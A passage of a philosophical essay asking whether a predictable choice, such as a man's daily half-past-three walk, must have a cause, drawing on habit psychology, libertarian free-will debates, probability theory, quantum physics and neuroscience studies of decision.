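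Armstrong's view can still be correct, despite this argument, if brittleness is identical to a physical state case by case. The phrase "the winning ticket" refers to a different piece of paper every week, but each week that piece of paper wins the prize. Similarly, "brittleness" may refer to one physical state in a window and another in a biscuit, and in each case the state does cause the shattering. No experiment could decide between the two positions. Treating a pane with heat to make it less brittle changes its physical structure and its brittleness in a single operation, and on either view the pane will then survive the blow.

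Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit later explained how a disposition could belong in a good explanation even if it were idle. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they consider a sealed glass vessel that cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules cracked the glass by striking it. The water's temperature ensured that some molecules or other would have enough energy to crack the glass, without itself striking anything. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain operations happen without itself moving any part of the machine. Unlike a list of the molecules involved, an explanation of this kind implies that the vessel would still have cracked if those particular molecules had missed.

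"Out of habit" can explain the walk in the same way. It implies that some learned state of the man's brain would send him out when the clock struck, and that the exact details of that state did not matter much. But this explains the walk only if he has such a state. In everyday speech, anyone who goes out daily at half past three has a habit of doing so, even if he thinks it over every afternoon. The neighbours can therefore call the walk a habit from their record alone, in which case "he went out from habit" means only that he went out as usual.

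*Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) recounts a complaint that the psychologist Icek Ajzen made about his own field in 1987. He thought it unhelpful to say that someone arrives on time because of a tendency to be punctual, since being punctual means arriving on time. He concluded that past behaviour had no useful place in causal models of action.

Psychologists who study habits now use the word more narrowly. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) defines them as dispositions to respond that are automatically activated by context cues, which are features of the situation that accompanied the response in the past. A cue may be a place, a person who is usually present, or the action that usually comes just before (Wood and Neal, 2007, *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals*). *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology* (Wood, 2017) describes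 habits as associations in memory between a context and a response, so the word there refers to something more like the basis of the disposition than the disposition itself. A man who decides afresh every afternoon to take a walk has no habit in this sense, however regular his walks are, so it would take an experiment to find out whether the walker has one.

### Past behaviour as a predictor

Ouellette and Wood combined 64 studies of how well past behaviour predicts intentions or later behaviour. In a typical study, people reported how often they had recently done something, such as exercising or wearing a seat belt, and what they intended to do. A week or two later, the researchers asked them what they had done. The average correlation between past and later behaviour was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Intentions predicted later behaviour somewhat better, at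 0.54.

The average covers two kinds of behaviour with very different correlations. For actions that people can do daily or weekly in stable surroundings, such as attending classes, the correlation between past and later behaviour was 0.59. For actions that come up only once or twice a year in less stable surroundings, such as giving blood, it was 0.27. Ouellette and Wood then estimated how much past behaviour and intention each contributed when the other stayed fixed. For the frequent actions, a difference of one standard deviation in past behaviour went with a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in later behaviour, compared with 0.27 for intention. For the rare actions, the figures were 0.12 for past behaviour and 0.62 for intention. Ouellette and Wood explain the contrast by proposing that a frequent action in a constant setting becomes automatic, while people have to think about whether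 to give blood.

These numbers come from comparing people with one another. Students who exercised more than others in the past tend to do so later, which fits more than one account of the walker. Reasons, like habits, are more likely to stay the same when surroundings do. Ouellette and Wood took account of several rival factors, including attitudes and social pressure, and past behaviour still helped predict later behaviour in most of the studies that allowed the check. They accept that a factor nobody measured could be responsible. The contrast between frequent and rare behaviour may also be less certain than it first looked. When Hagger, Polet and Lintunen pooled studies of health behaviour in 2018, they did not find a significantly larger effect of past behaviour for frequent actions.

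Ajzen himself, in effect, attributes the correlation to a common cause. Someone who took the bus last month because the stop is nearby and the alternatives are poor will take it next month for the same reasons. The earlier trips indicate those reasons, much as a barometer indicates air pressure. If this is right, past behaviour should stop predicting later behaviour when the reasons change.

Bamberg, Ajzen and Schmidt, in *Choice of Travel Mode in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, tested this at the University of Giessen in Germany, which introduced a prepaid bus ticket for all its students in 1994. They surveyed students two months before the ticket and again a year later. The proportion who came to campus by bus on the day of the survey rose from 15 to 36 per cent. Before the ticket, students' attitudes, intentions and related beliefs accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in bus use,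 and adding how often they had taken the bus in the past raised this to 64 per cent. After the ticket, the same reports of past bus use did not improve the prediction.

We would expect this from a mere sign of the old reasons, but every student got the ticket, so there was no control group. The reports of past bus use were also a year older by the second survey, so they might have predicted less well even without the ticket. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, add that the ticket might have disrupted students' habits directly or only through their intentions, and that the analysis did not separate these possibilities.

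Bamberg and colleagues tried to measure habit independently. They asked students to name quickly, without much thought, the transport they would use for ten activities, such as a summer trip to a lake or an evening in a bar. Habit measured this way did not explain the link between recent and current bus use. But if habits depend on particular cues, a student's answer about a trip to the lake may reveal little about whether they take the bus out of habit on a weekday morning.

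Intention, the cause Ajzen prefers, also predicts behaviour better than it changes it. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, warn that how well a variable predicts behaviour does not show how much manipulating that variable would change behaviour. They cite an analysis of experiments that manipulated intentions, in which a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations.

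Ajzen's argument is compatible with past behaviour having some causal role. Albarracín and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*, point out that people sometimes think about the consequences of something they have done, and that these thoughts can guide what they do next. People may also use the fact that they did it before as a shortcut to a decision. The walker might go out today partly because he remembers going out yesterday. Yesterday's walk would then help cause today's through his memory, though a false memory would have the same effect.

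### Changing the cue

Experimenters have to change the cue to find out whether it produces a habitual action, and change the reasons to find out whether the action depends on them. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) did both in a popcorn experiment reported in *The Pull of the Past*. They drew on experiments in which animals had pressed a lever for food so often that they kept pressing even after the food lost its value, for example because the animals were full.

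In the first experiment, 98 people watched film trailers in a campus cinema and 60 watched music videos in a nearby meeting room. Everyone received a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, and the experimenters weighed the boxes before and after. The participants then rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate it at the cinema. They liked the stale popcorn less, whether or not they were habitual popcorn eaters. In the cinema, people with weak habits ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, by 30 per cent of a box. People with strong habits ate roughly 63 per cent of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, people with equally strong cinema habits ate less of the stale popcorn, by 23 per cent of a box.

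The second experiment took place entirely in the cinema, with 89 people. Each held the box by a handle that left only one hand free. Strong-habit participants who ate with their usual hand again ate no less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Among those who had to use the other hand, the share of the box eaten was about 13 percentage points lower when the popcorn was stale. Neal and colleagues infer that the cinema triggers a learned response, and that using the other hand interrupts it long enough for people to act on their dislike.

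The meeting room is like the stopped clock, because it removes the cue but leaves the person's preferences unchanged. The stale popcorn is like the payment, because it removes a reason for acting but leaves the cue in place. The results are what we would expect if a cue triggers the behaviour of people with strong habits, but the evidence is not strong. The experimenters did not assign the habits, so frequent popcorn eaters may differ from other people in other ways. In the first experiment, they also recruited the cinema group just before a film and the other group through flyers. Strong-habit participants in the cinema ate less stale popcorn than fresh, by about 10 per cent of the box. This difference was too small for the test to detect, but that does not show that staleness had no effect.

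The statistics are fragile too. The theory predicts that the effect of staleness depends on habit and cue together, and tests of this gave p-values of 0.043 and 0.029 in the two experiments. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and psychologists conventionally require it to be below 0.05.) When Neal and colleagues allowed for how much each person liked the popcorn, the values rose to 0.07 and 0.13. They suggest the second experiment was too small for this further test.

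Wood and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the everyday lives of 115 students who were moving to a new university. About a month before the first term and again four weeks into it, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, in what circumstances, and what they intended to do. The researchers calculated the strength of each old habit by multiplying how often the student had done the activity by how constant the circumstances had been.

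Students with strong exercise habits kept them up if they could exercise in the same kind of place as before, such as a gym or at home, but exercised less if the place changed. The change made little difference to students whose habits had been weak. Intentions also began to matter when circumstances changed. Among students with strong habits who thought the setting was much the same, those who intended to exercise more did not do so. Among those with equally strong habits who thought it had changed a lot, each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale went with about half a standard deviation more exercise.

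These students all changed university, so the study avoids comparing people who moved with people who stayed. But whose gym changed was not random, and a student who cared about exercise might have looked harder for a similar one. Wood and colleagues also tried four measures of circumstances for each activity, and for exercise and for television only two of the four showed the predicted pattern, one of them only marginally.

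They had also asked about breakfast but could not find its cue. After talking to the students, they concluded that the cue was often the time of day, which they had not measured. A researcher who studied the walker's street, his companions and his coat could likewise overlook the time of day.

If he goes out because the clock strikes, then both the striking and the association in his memory cause the walk, since he would have stayed in his chair if either had been missing. The earlier walks are indirect causes, because he acquired the association by taking them. No single one matters much, and if rain had kept him in yesterday, he would still go out today. The neighbours' record of those walks is not a cause, since he would still leave at half past three if it were destroyed or full of mistakes. If he instead decides afresh every afternoon, the earlier walks need not have contributed even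 indirectly. They are then related to today's walk as the shadow's earlier positions are to its present one, because his unchanging reasons produce all the walks.

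## Could a predictable choice have no cause at all?

Perhaps the half-past-three walker freely chooses to go out each afternoon, and nothing causes his choices. If his neighbours could still predict them, the strong claim would be true. The economist Bryan Caplan defends this view of choice in *A Short Essay on the Freedom of the Will*. He believes in libertarian free will, the view that some choices are free and not determined by earlier events. On his account, a person's will causes actions by making choices, but nothing causes the choices. He sees no conflict with the principle that every effect has a cause, because he denies that a choice is an effect. He rejects the stronger principle that every change has a cause, saying that he observes uncaused changes whenever he contemplates his own choices.

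Opponents often object that people behave too regularly for their choices to be uncaused. Some groups consistently behave differently from others, even in matters that Caplan counts as free. He answers that their members make different choices on average. A typical criminal makes a long series of brutal choices, but the pattern does not show that any of them was not a choice. If one person can choose consistently and freely, Caplan sees no reason why a group could not.

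This answer explains how free choices could have formed a pattern in the past. But a past pattern makes the next choice predictable only if there is reason to expect the pattern to continue, and Caplan does not give one.

### The replies to Caplan

Members of an email discussion list debated the essay in early 1995. Sides (1995), in *Re: On Free Will*, replied as a compatibilist, someone who thinks that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. He described Caplan's free choices as neither random nor caused in the way that earlier events cause a billiard ball to move. (Cummins, who thinks a freely rolling ball's motion has no cause, would have needed a different comparison.)

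In reply to Caplan's point about patterns, Bill Adlam thought that we might learn something about the rules that govern people's behaviour from its regularity, but not whether anything causes it. Caplan's opponents therefore cannot infer from a steady crime rate that something causes the crimes, and Caplan cannot use the consistency of people's choices as evidence that the choices are uncaused. Caplan relies on introspection for that claim, which Adlam also questioned. Adlam granted that people often observe no cause of their choices, but he doubted that they ever observe that there is none. People can fail to observe a cause that exists, as when someone watches a barometer's needle fall without seeing the air pressure drop.

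Michael Huemer agreed with Caplan that people have free will, but thought he had left their choices unexplained. Caplan says we can explain a choice by describing the person's motives, as long as we remember that the person chose to act on them. Huemer asked what explains the choice to act on them. If an earlier choice explains it, the same question arises about that one, so the series has to end in a choice that nothing explains. The walker would have made such a choice every afternoon, with the same result on 990 afternoons out of 1,000, which seems harder to accept than one inexplicable event in a person's life.

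In a later message to another critic, Caplan denied that an uncaused will would leave him at the mercy of its whims, because he and his will are the same thing. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the will would choose the same thing day after day. He also accepted that, on his view, it is not yet a fact today that he will do something tomorrow, even if he goes on to do it. He wasn't sure how to distinguish such a claim from an ordinary prediction. A forecaster can still give tomorrow's walk a probability of 0.99, since a probability does not require the outcome to be a fact already.

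### What other theories of free choice let a predictor know

Philosophers have developed views like Caplan's in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes several non-causal theories, on which a free action need not have a cause. Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann have worked out the fullest versions, and Stewart Goetz has defended another. Some non-causal theorists say that a free action cannot have a cause, while others say it can have a cause that does not determine it.

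Ginet distinguishes basic actions by how they feel. It seems to the agent as if she is directly making the action happen, though he doesn't think she literally causes it. To explain how she can act for a reason that does not cause her action, he imagines a woman who has left her glasses in a room where a friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses, and she would also like to wake him for company, although she knows he needs the sleep. According to Ginet, she goes in for the glasses if she already wanted them, remembers this as she enters, and intends her entering to satisfy that desire. She does not go in to wake her friend unless she intends that too. Critics reply that if only the desire for company played any part in bringing her into the room, she went in to wake him, whatever she intended. They also object that a scientist could stimulate someone's brain to produce an event with the right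 feel, and this would hardly be the person's own action.

A predictor who knew everything about the woman just before she moved would know both of her desires. But the intention that makes one of them her reason comes only with the action. The predictor could therefore list the reasons she might act on, but Ginet's theory gives no way to work out how likely she is to act on each. A predictor would be in much the same position under McCann's theory. McCann treats a decision as a spontaneous, creative act, and identifies the agent's reason by the goal contained in the intention that the decision forms.

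On Timothy O'Connor's agent-causal theory, a free decision consists in the agent's causing an intention. The intention has a cause, the agent, but the agent's causing of it has none. The agent is a lasting thing rather than an event, and so can't be an effect, though many events involving the agent are effects. A desire can help to explain the decision if the agent already had it and forms an intention to satisfy it, but the desire causes neither the decision nor the intention. Randolph Clarke's version lets the agent's reasons be causes too. Suppose that Leo could either lie or tell the truth, and that his reasons for each give it some probability. Whichever he decides to do, his reasons for it help to cause the decision, but the decision happens only if Leo also causes it.

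A predictor who knew these probabilities could forecast Leo's decision about as well as anyone could. The probabilities would have to be objective, meaning that they don't depend on what anyone knows. Many libertarians, including O'Connor, accept that free choices have objective probabilities, but others see little reason to. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, argues that neither the way our reasons seem to pull on us nor the metaphysics of causation supports assigning particular probabilities to free choices. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, rejects the argument that, because we are usually more motivated to choose some options than others, free choices must have objective probabilities.

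### Pundik's argument that nobody could know the probabilities

Pundik (2019) argues in *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?* that even if free choices have objective probabilities, nobody could know them. He starts from a rule, drawn from Reichenbach's principle, that we may infer one fact from another only if a causal link or a common cause connects facts of those kinds. For example, the number of people who drowned in swimming pools rose and fell for some years with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in. But the films give us no basis for predicting next year's drownings, because no such link connects the two.

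Pundik then applies this to the philosopher Robert Lockie's libertarian theory, using the example of someone who would certainly refuse to torture an innocent person for $10. He looks for something that could cause the refusal and so allow us to predict it. The cause can't be the person's moral character, because Lockie denies that any part of a person determines the person's choices. It can't be the person's reasons, because on Lockie's theory reasons do not cause actions. An objective probability that helped to produce the choice from outside would take control away from the person. The only remaining candidate is the person as a whole, but each person is unique and no law governs what a free person does, so we cannot learn the probability of refusal by watching other people.

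Pundik sets aside predictions based on a person's own earlier free actions and doesn't explain what would justify them. The walker's neighbours make only predictions of this kind. By Pundik's own rule, these predictions need a causal connection between the walks, and only the man himself is left to provide it. If something about the man stays the same and produces each walk, the neighbours can predict the next one, but then the man's choices have a cause.

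The rule may be too strict. If nine of the ten balls in a jar are blue, we can give a ball drawn at random a 90 per cent chance of being blue without supposing that being in the jar makes balls blue. Pundik accepts that this may be so, but points out that the ball comes from the jar we counted. To infer anything about another jar, we would need some connection between the two. Tomorrow's walk is like a ball from another jar, because it is not among the walks the neighbours have counted.

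In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik considers the more radical idea that free actions have no probabilities at all. He argues that this idea would justify the reluctance of criminal courts to use crime rates or past convictions as evidence of guilt, but he does not claim that it is true. He imagines a man outside a bank, deciding whether to rob it. On this view, if the man's choice is free, even an observer who knew everything could not assign it a probability. Someone who drinks coffee almost every morning is predictable only because something like a caffeine addiction determines the action, which also makes it unfree.

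On this theory, the strong claim is false of choices, because predictable choices have causes and free choices are unpredictable. Pundik also reports a suggestion by the legal theorist Sela that a person might drink coffee unfreely on most mornings but choose freely on Tuesdays. The other mornings would create the pattern and be irrelevant to what the person does on a Tuesday. But if the person had also drunk coffee every Tuesday for ten years, about 520 matching free choices would have no explanation.

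Many libertarians could accept that the walker is a poor example of freedom. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) bases his theory on "torn decisions", in which someone has reasons for several options and chooses without settling which is best. He also describes people whose desires give each choice a probability of at least 0.9999999. Their choices are strictly undetermined, but he denies that these people have libertarian freedom, because the tiny remaining uncertainty does nothing to make the choices their own.

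### Is a long run of free choices just luck?

Suppose the walker has gone out on each of the last 100 afternoons, and nothing has ever made going out more likely than staying in. If the choices were independent and the probability of going out were 0.5 each time, the chance of such a run would be (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. The run would also give the neighbours no reason to expect another walk, because the probability of a walk tomorrow would still be 0.5. The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a related objection to agent-causal theories. He argues that if physics gives our bodily movements certain probabilities, free choices that physics does not govern could match those probabilities only by a wild coincidence.

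A defender of uncaused choices can reply that an undetermined choice need not have equal odds. If the man has a 0.99 chance of going out each day, a run of 100 walks has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it would not be surprising. But what keeps his chance at 0.99 every day? If his reasons do, then changing them would change the chance, and they would count as causes on the interventionist account. The defender could instead say that the choices have no probabilities. Then the run would not be improbable, but we also couldn't call his next walk probable.

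Peter van Inwagen's "rollback" argument against undetermined free choices raises a similar issue. In it, God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before Alice decides whether to lie, and lets events run forward again. If the proportion of lies settles towards some number, that number seems to be the objective probability of her lying, and van Inwagen concludes that her choice is a matter of chance. Buchak (2013), in *Free Acts and Chance*, replies that we have no good reason to assume that the proportion would settle. If Alice's choice has no probability, the proportion might never settle. This reply protects free choices from the argument, but it makes the walker harder to understand, because if his proportion of walks stays near 0.99 from year to year, he is behaving as if he has a steady chance of going out.

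### The rule of succession

The neighbours may feel entitled to ignore these difficulties and simply extrapolate. Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a formula for this in the eighteenth century, known as the rule of succession. If something has happened on s out of n occasions, the probability that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 100 walks in 100 days, the probability of a walk the next day is 101/102, or about 0.99. The formula for this probability has no term for causes, but it depends on an assumption about the days.

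Suppose that before they begin to keep a record, the neighbours think every possible total number of walks is equally likely. They also think that, for any given total, the walks are equally likely to fall on any of the days. Over 100 days there could be anything from 0 to 100 walks, which makes 101 possible totals, so the probability of 100 walks is 1/101. Over 101 days there are 102 possible totals, so the probability of 101 walks is 1/102. Therefore

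P(walk on day 101 | 100 walks in 100 days) = (1/102) / (1/101) = 101/102

Now suppose that they instead think every possible sequence of days with and without walks is equally likely. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences for the first 100 days and 2¹⁰¹ for the first 101, so

P(walk on day 101 | 100 walks in 100 days) = (1/2¹⁰¹) / (1/2¹⁰⁰) = 1/2

On this assumption, the forecast would stay the same however long the record of walks. Of the two assumptions, only the one about totals lets the neighbours learn from experience, though both look like honest ways of admitting ignorance.

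Assuming that all totals are equally likely amounts to assuming that the man has the same chance of going out each day, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. He is then like the coin of unknown bias, since each walk is evidence about something that stays the same. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that the neighbours don't have to believe that this chance exists. They only have to treat the days as exchangeable, which means that the probability they give a record depends on how many walks it contains and not on their order. Anyone who treats an endless series of days this way will reason as if there were an unknown chance.

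The neighbours can therefore use the rule of succession even if the walks have no cause, but they must treat past days as informative about future ones. Someone who was sure that nothing carries over from one afternoon to the next would have no reason to start from equally likely totals instead of equally likely sequences.

Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, similarly says of statistical frequencies in general that we should expect them to continue depending on whether we think the other causal factors will stay reasonably stable. Laplace also saw the limits of his rule. Assuming 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident.

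### The Humean reply

A follower of Hume can reply that no regularity has what the coincidence objection requires. We expect windows to break when stones hit them, though for a Humean no hidden power forces them to. If a regularity without such a power is just luck, then every regularity in nature is luck. Adding something to explain the regularity would not help, because that thing would also have to behave regularly. On this view, the neighbours can expect another walk for the same reason that they expect windows to break.

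This defends the neighbours' prediction well, but it makes it harder to say that the walk is uncaused. On the simple regularity account, if a walk always follows the clock's striking half past three, the striking may count as its cause. Hume himself took the regularity of human behaviour as evidence that the same kind of causal necessity applies to people and to objects. He thought that a purse of gold left on the pavement at Charing Cross was as sure to disappear as any physical event was to happen.

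To support the strong claim, a Humean would have to suppose that the man goes out on 99 per cent of afternoons but his walks do not regularly follow anything else. His neighbours could then predict his walks from this frequency alone. This scenario is coherent and compatible with Reichenbach's principle, but it would be hard to establish because the neighbours would have to rule out every earlier event that might be connected with the walks.

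Dupré draws the opposite conclusion from the regularity of human behaviour. He thinks most of the world has much less causal order than philosophers suppose, and that people are unusual because they create it, for example by building straight roads and carrying out plans together. For Dupré, freedom is a power to cause things, so a reliable walker shows how much order a person can bring about.

### Radioactive decay

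Physics provides a much better example of events that are predictable although nothing settles them in advance. About 22 milligrams of iodine-131 contains 10²⁰ atoms, and its half-life is about eight days, which means that each atom has a probability of 0.5 of decaying in that time. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a particular atom will decay. But after one half-life, almost exactly half of them will have done so. The typical departure from half is

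√(10²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 × 10⁹ atoms

Compared with the 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms expected to decay, this is about one part in 10¹⁰.

A single atom's decay is also predictable over a long enough period. The probability that it will decay within seven half-lives, or about 56 days, is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 0.992, which makes its decay slightly more predictable than the man's walk. So the coincidence objection fails if it assumes that events can form a reliable pattern only when something determines each one.

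The atoms decay in a predictable pattern because they all have the same fixed chance of decaying, which depends on the structure of the nucleus. Iodine-127 has four fewer neutrons than iodine-131 and doesn't decay. If someone could turn an iodine-131 nucleus into an iodine-127 nucleus, its probability of decaying would fall to zero. On the interventionist account, the structure of the nucleus is therefore a cause of the decay, even though it doesn't determine when the decay happens. Dupré likewise argues that there is still a complete causal truth about each situation under quantum mechanics, but that this truth gives the exact probability of every outcome instead of a single outcome.

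The comparison is also awkward for Caplan. Huemer pointed out that an atom with a 50 per cent chance of decaying can either decay or not while everything else stays the same, so by Caplan's definition it seems to have free will. Caplan's essay rules this out by insisting that chance is as incompatible with freedom as determinism is. He imagines that the roll of a die determines what he does. If all six faces led to the same action, he would clearly be unfree, and he thinks he would be no freer if each face led to a different one. But if his choices have no fixed chances, he cannot explain their regularity the way physicists explain the regularity of decay.

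### Entangled particles

Physicists can also prepare two electrons together so that the result of measuring one predicts the result for the other. If two experimenters measure the electrons' spins along the same direction, one will get "up" and the other "down". Each experimenter has a 0.5 chance of either result, but whoever gets "up" can be certain that the other will get "down", even if the measurements are so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time.

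In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that no explanation based on an ordinary common cause could account for all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Packing a pair of gloves is an example of such a cause. If someone puts one glove in each of two boxes, a person who opens one box and finds the left glove knows that the other contains the right one. If the electrons were like the gloves, there would be nothing strange about predicting one from the other.

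A simple version of his argument uses three directions at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose each electron leaves the source with a fixed result for each direction. The second electron's results must be the reverse of the first's, because the experimenters always disagree when they choose the same direction. The first electron has three results, each either "up" or "down", so at least two of them must be the same. If the experimenters choose those two directions, one each, they will disagree. At least one of the three possible pairs of directions therefore produces disagreement, so experimenters who pick two different directions at random should disagree at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will disagree only a quarter of the time, and experiments on entangled particles have matched its predictions.

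The argument assumes that nothing passes between the electrons and that their fixed results do not depend on which directions the experimenters will choose. Some physicists would give up one of these assumptions to keep a causal explanation. If both are true, Reichenbach's principle fails in its original form, because no earlier common cause screens off the two results from each other.

This strongly supports the modest claim, because one result predicts the other with certainty even though neither experimenter can affect what the other sees by choosing what to measure. It supports the strong claim less. If the source had prepared the two electrons separately, their results would not have matched, so the joint preparation is a cause of the correlation on the interventionist account, though not a common cause of the kind Reichenbach described. Also, nothing similar seems to connect one person's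 choices on different days, since nobody has found a law that relates them as precisely.

### Causes that do not determine their effects

Whether the atom's decay and the electrons' results count as uncaused depends on whether a cause must guarantee its effect. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in a 1971 lecture, *Causality and Determination*, that it need not. An effect comes from its cause, she said, and something can come from a cause that might not have produced it. For example, we can know that a man caught a disease from someone he met, even though many people who meet a sick person stay well. In another example, which she took from the physicist Richard Feynman, someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if the bomb explodes, we know what caused the explosion.

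Philosophers who wanted free choices to be undetermined once had to say they were also uncaused. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people assumed that all causes determine their effects, and the idea of probabilistic causes became popular only in the twentieth century. Event-causal libertarians now say that a person's reasons can cause a free choice without determining it. Critics object that such a choice is partly luck, since the person might have chosen differently with exactly the same reasons. Caplan's die illustrates the same objection, although the die that controls the person's actions is outside him, while the walker's reasons are his own.

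If causes need not determine their effects, an undetermined choice can still have causes. The strong claim therefore requires a choice that nothing makes even slightly more or less likely. Pundik suggests that reasons might merely enable a free choice, because people cannot seriously consider an option that they have no reason to take. But removing an enabling reason would remove the option and so change what the person might do, which an interventionist would count as a causal influence. A walker whose choices had no causes would be just as likely to go out with a high fever, or after he had stopped enjoying walks. But a walker's neighbours would surely think him less likely to go out if they heard that he had a fever.

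## What does success or failure in predicting a choice show about its causes?

People may draw conclusions about the causes of a choice from how well others can predict it. One person may hear that the walker's neighbours are right on 99 afternoons in 100 and conclude that something makes him go out, while another may hear about the afternoon they got wrong and conclude that nothing does.

### Foreknowledge

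Christian philosophers faced the first inference in an extreme form, because they believed that God knows every human choice in advance and is never wrong. Augustine compared foreknowledge to memory in *On Free Choice of the Will*, finished around 395. My remembering what you did does not force you to have done it, and in the same way God's knowing that you will sin does not force you to sin. Boethius returned to the problem around 524 in *The Consolation of Philosophy*, pointing out that our watching a charioteer does not make him turn the horses.

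Boethius also considered the worry that foreknowledge, even if it doesn't make an act necessary, is a sign that something else has. He answered that a sign only shows what is already there, so anyone who thinks foreknown acts are necessary must prove it by some other argument. But a sign can still be good evidence. A low barometer reading is good evidence of low pressure, and a perfect record of predicting someone's choices might likewise be good evidence that something produces them.

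Boethius could avoid this conclusion because he thought God is outside time and sees tomorrow's act as we see something happening in front of us. On this view, the act explains the knowledge, and nothing that exists today has to be connected with the act. Human forecasters have to infer tomorrow's choice from facts they already have, such as a record of past walks or a brain scan, so it makes sense to ask what connects those facts with the choice.

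### Steady marriage rates

Kant raised a similar question about whole populations in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*. People marry by free choice, so there seems to be no rule for calculating the number of marriages in advance. Yet the yearly tables of large countries showed that marriages follow stable laws, much as the weather does over a year even though nobody can predict it for each day.

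Nineteenth-century writers found the same steadiness in crime and suicide but disagreed about what it meant. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, thought that the effects of individual free choices cancel out in a large population, leaving only the effects of general social conditions. His view allowed each person some freedom, but the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle thought the figures ruled it out. In his *History of Civilization in England* (1857), Buckle pointed out that even the number of letters posted without an address is much the same every year, and he concluded that the state of society produces people's actions.

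Steady totals fit both views. Suppose a country has a million unmarried adults, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of marrying this year. The expected number of marriages is 10,000, and the typical departure from it is

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

A forecaster can predict the number of marriages in a year to within about 1 per cent while having almost no idea who will marry, just as a physicist can predict how many iodine atoms will decay without knowing which ones. But the total would also be steady if 10,000 people each year had decisive reasons to marry and nobody else had any reason to.

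Changes in the totals are more informative. Buckle noted that more people in England married when grain was cheap. On the interventionist account, the price of grain is a cause of some of these marriages if lowering it would lead to more of them. In the 1870s, the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis compared the yearly variation in such figures with the variation that independent, constant chances would produce. Most of the social statistics he examined varied more than that, as we would expect if harvests, wars or other events changed many people's chances at once. This is evidence that circumstances influence people's choices, though it doesn't show that circumstances determine any particular choice.

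### Predicting a choice from a brain scan

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) used brain scans to study individual choices. People lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In nearly nine out of ten cases, that letter had appeared in the last second before the press.

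The scanner measured blood flow in the brain every two seconds, and the researchers trained a program to use local patterns in these measurements to predict which button each person would choose. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice 7 seconds before people were aware of making it. Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, so the activity itself may have occurred up to 10 seconds before they were aware of choosing.

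These early predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. We can express this in bits, the measure of uncertainty that Song and colleagues applied to phone users. Someone who has no idea which of two buttons a person will press faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and someone who can predict it with 60 per cent accuracy still faces 0.97 bits. The result is interesting because the information came so early, but it reduced the uncertainty by only about 0.03 bits.

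Soon and colleagues say that unconscious activity had influenced the decision by the time people became aware of it, but their predictions alone don't show this. The early activity might have made people more likely to press one button. Or people might already have been leaning towards one button for some other reason, such as what they had pressed before, and this might have produced both the activity and the choice. The researchers did check that the scanner was not just picking up information left over from the previous press. But to show that the activity was a cause, someone would have to change it, perhaps with a magnetic pulse to the scalp, and see whether people's choices changed.

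John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, and his colleagues were cautious about free will. In a press release on the German science news service idw, they said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared.

### The readiness potential

Older experiments tried to predict when people would move, rather than which button they would press. Electrodes on the scalp usually record a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that begins a second or two before a voluntary movement. People typically report deciding to move only in the last fraction of a second before they do. In the 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet inferred from this gap that the brain starts to act before the person consciously decides to.

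Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, gave a different explanation. In their model, activity drifts up and down partly at random, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers usually line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording then ends at the threshold, so the average slopes upwards to it, even though no decision took place where the slope begins. Schurger and his colleagues also found, as their model predicted, that when an unexpected sound told people to press a button, their fastest responses tended to follow a build-up that had begun well before the sound, although they were not preparing to move then.

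If this is right, the start of the build-up doesn't mark an unconscious decision. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What is the readiness potential?*, say that models of this kind should make us reconsider whether the readiness potential is a real signal with effects in the brain. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the potential could be predictive even if it is only a by-product, because it comes before both the action and the person's awareness of deciding.

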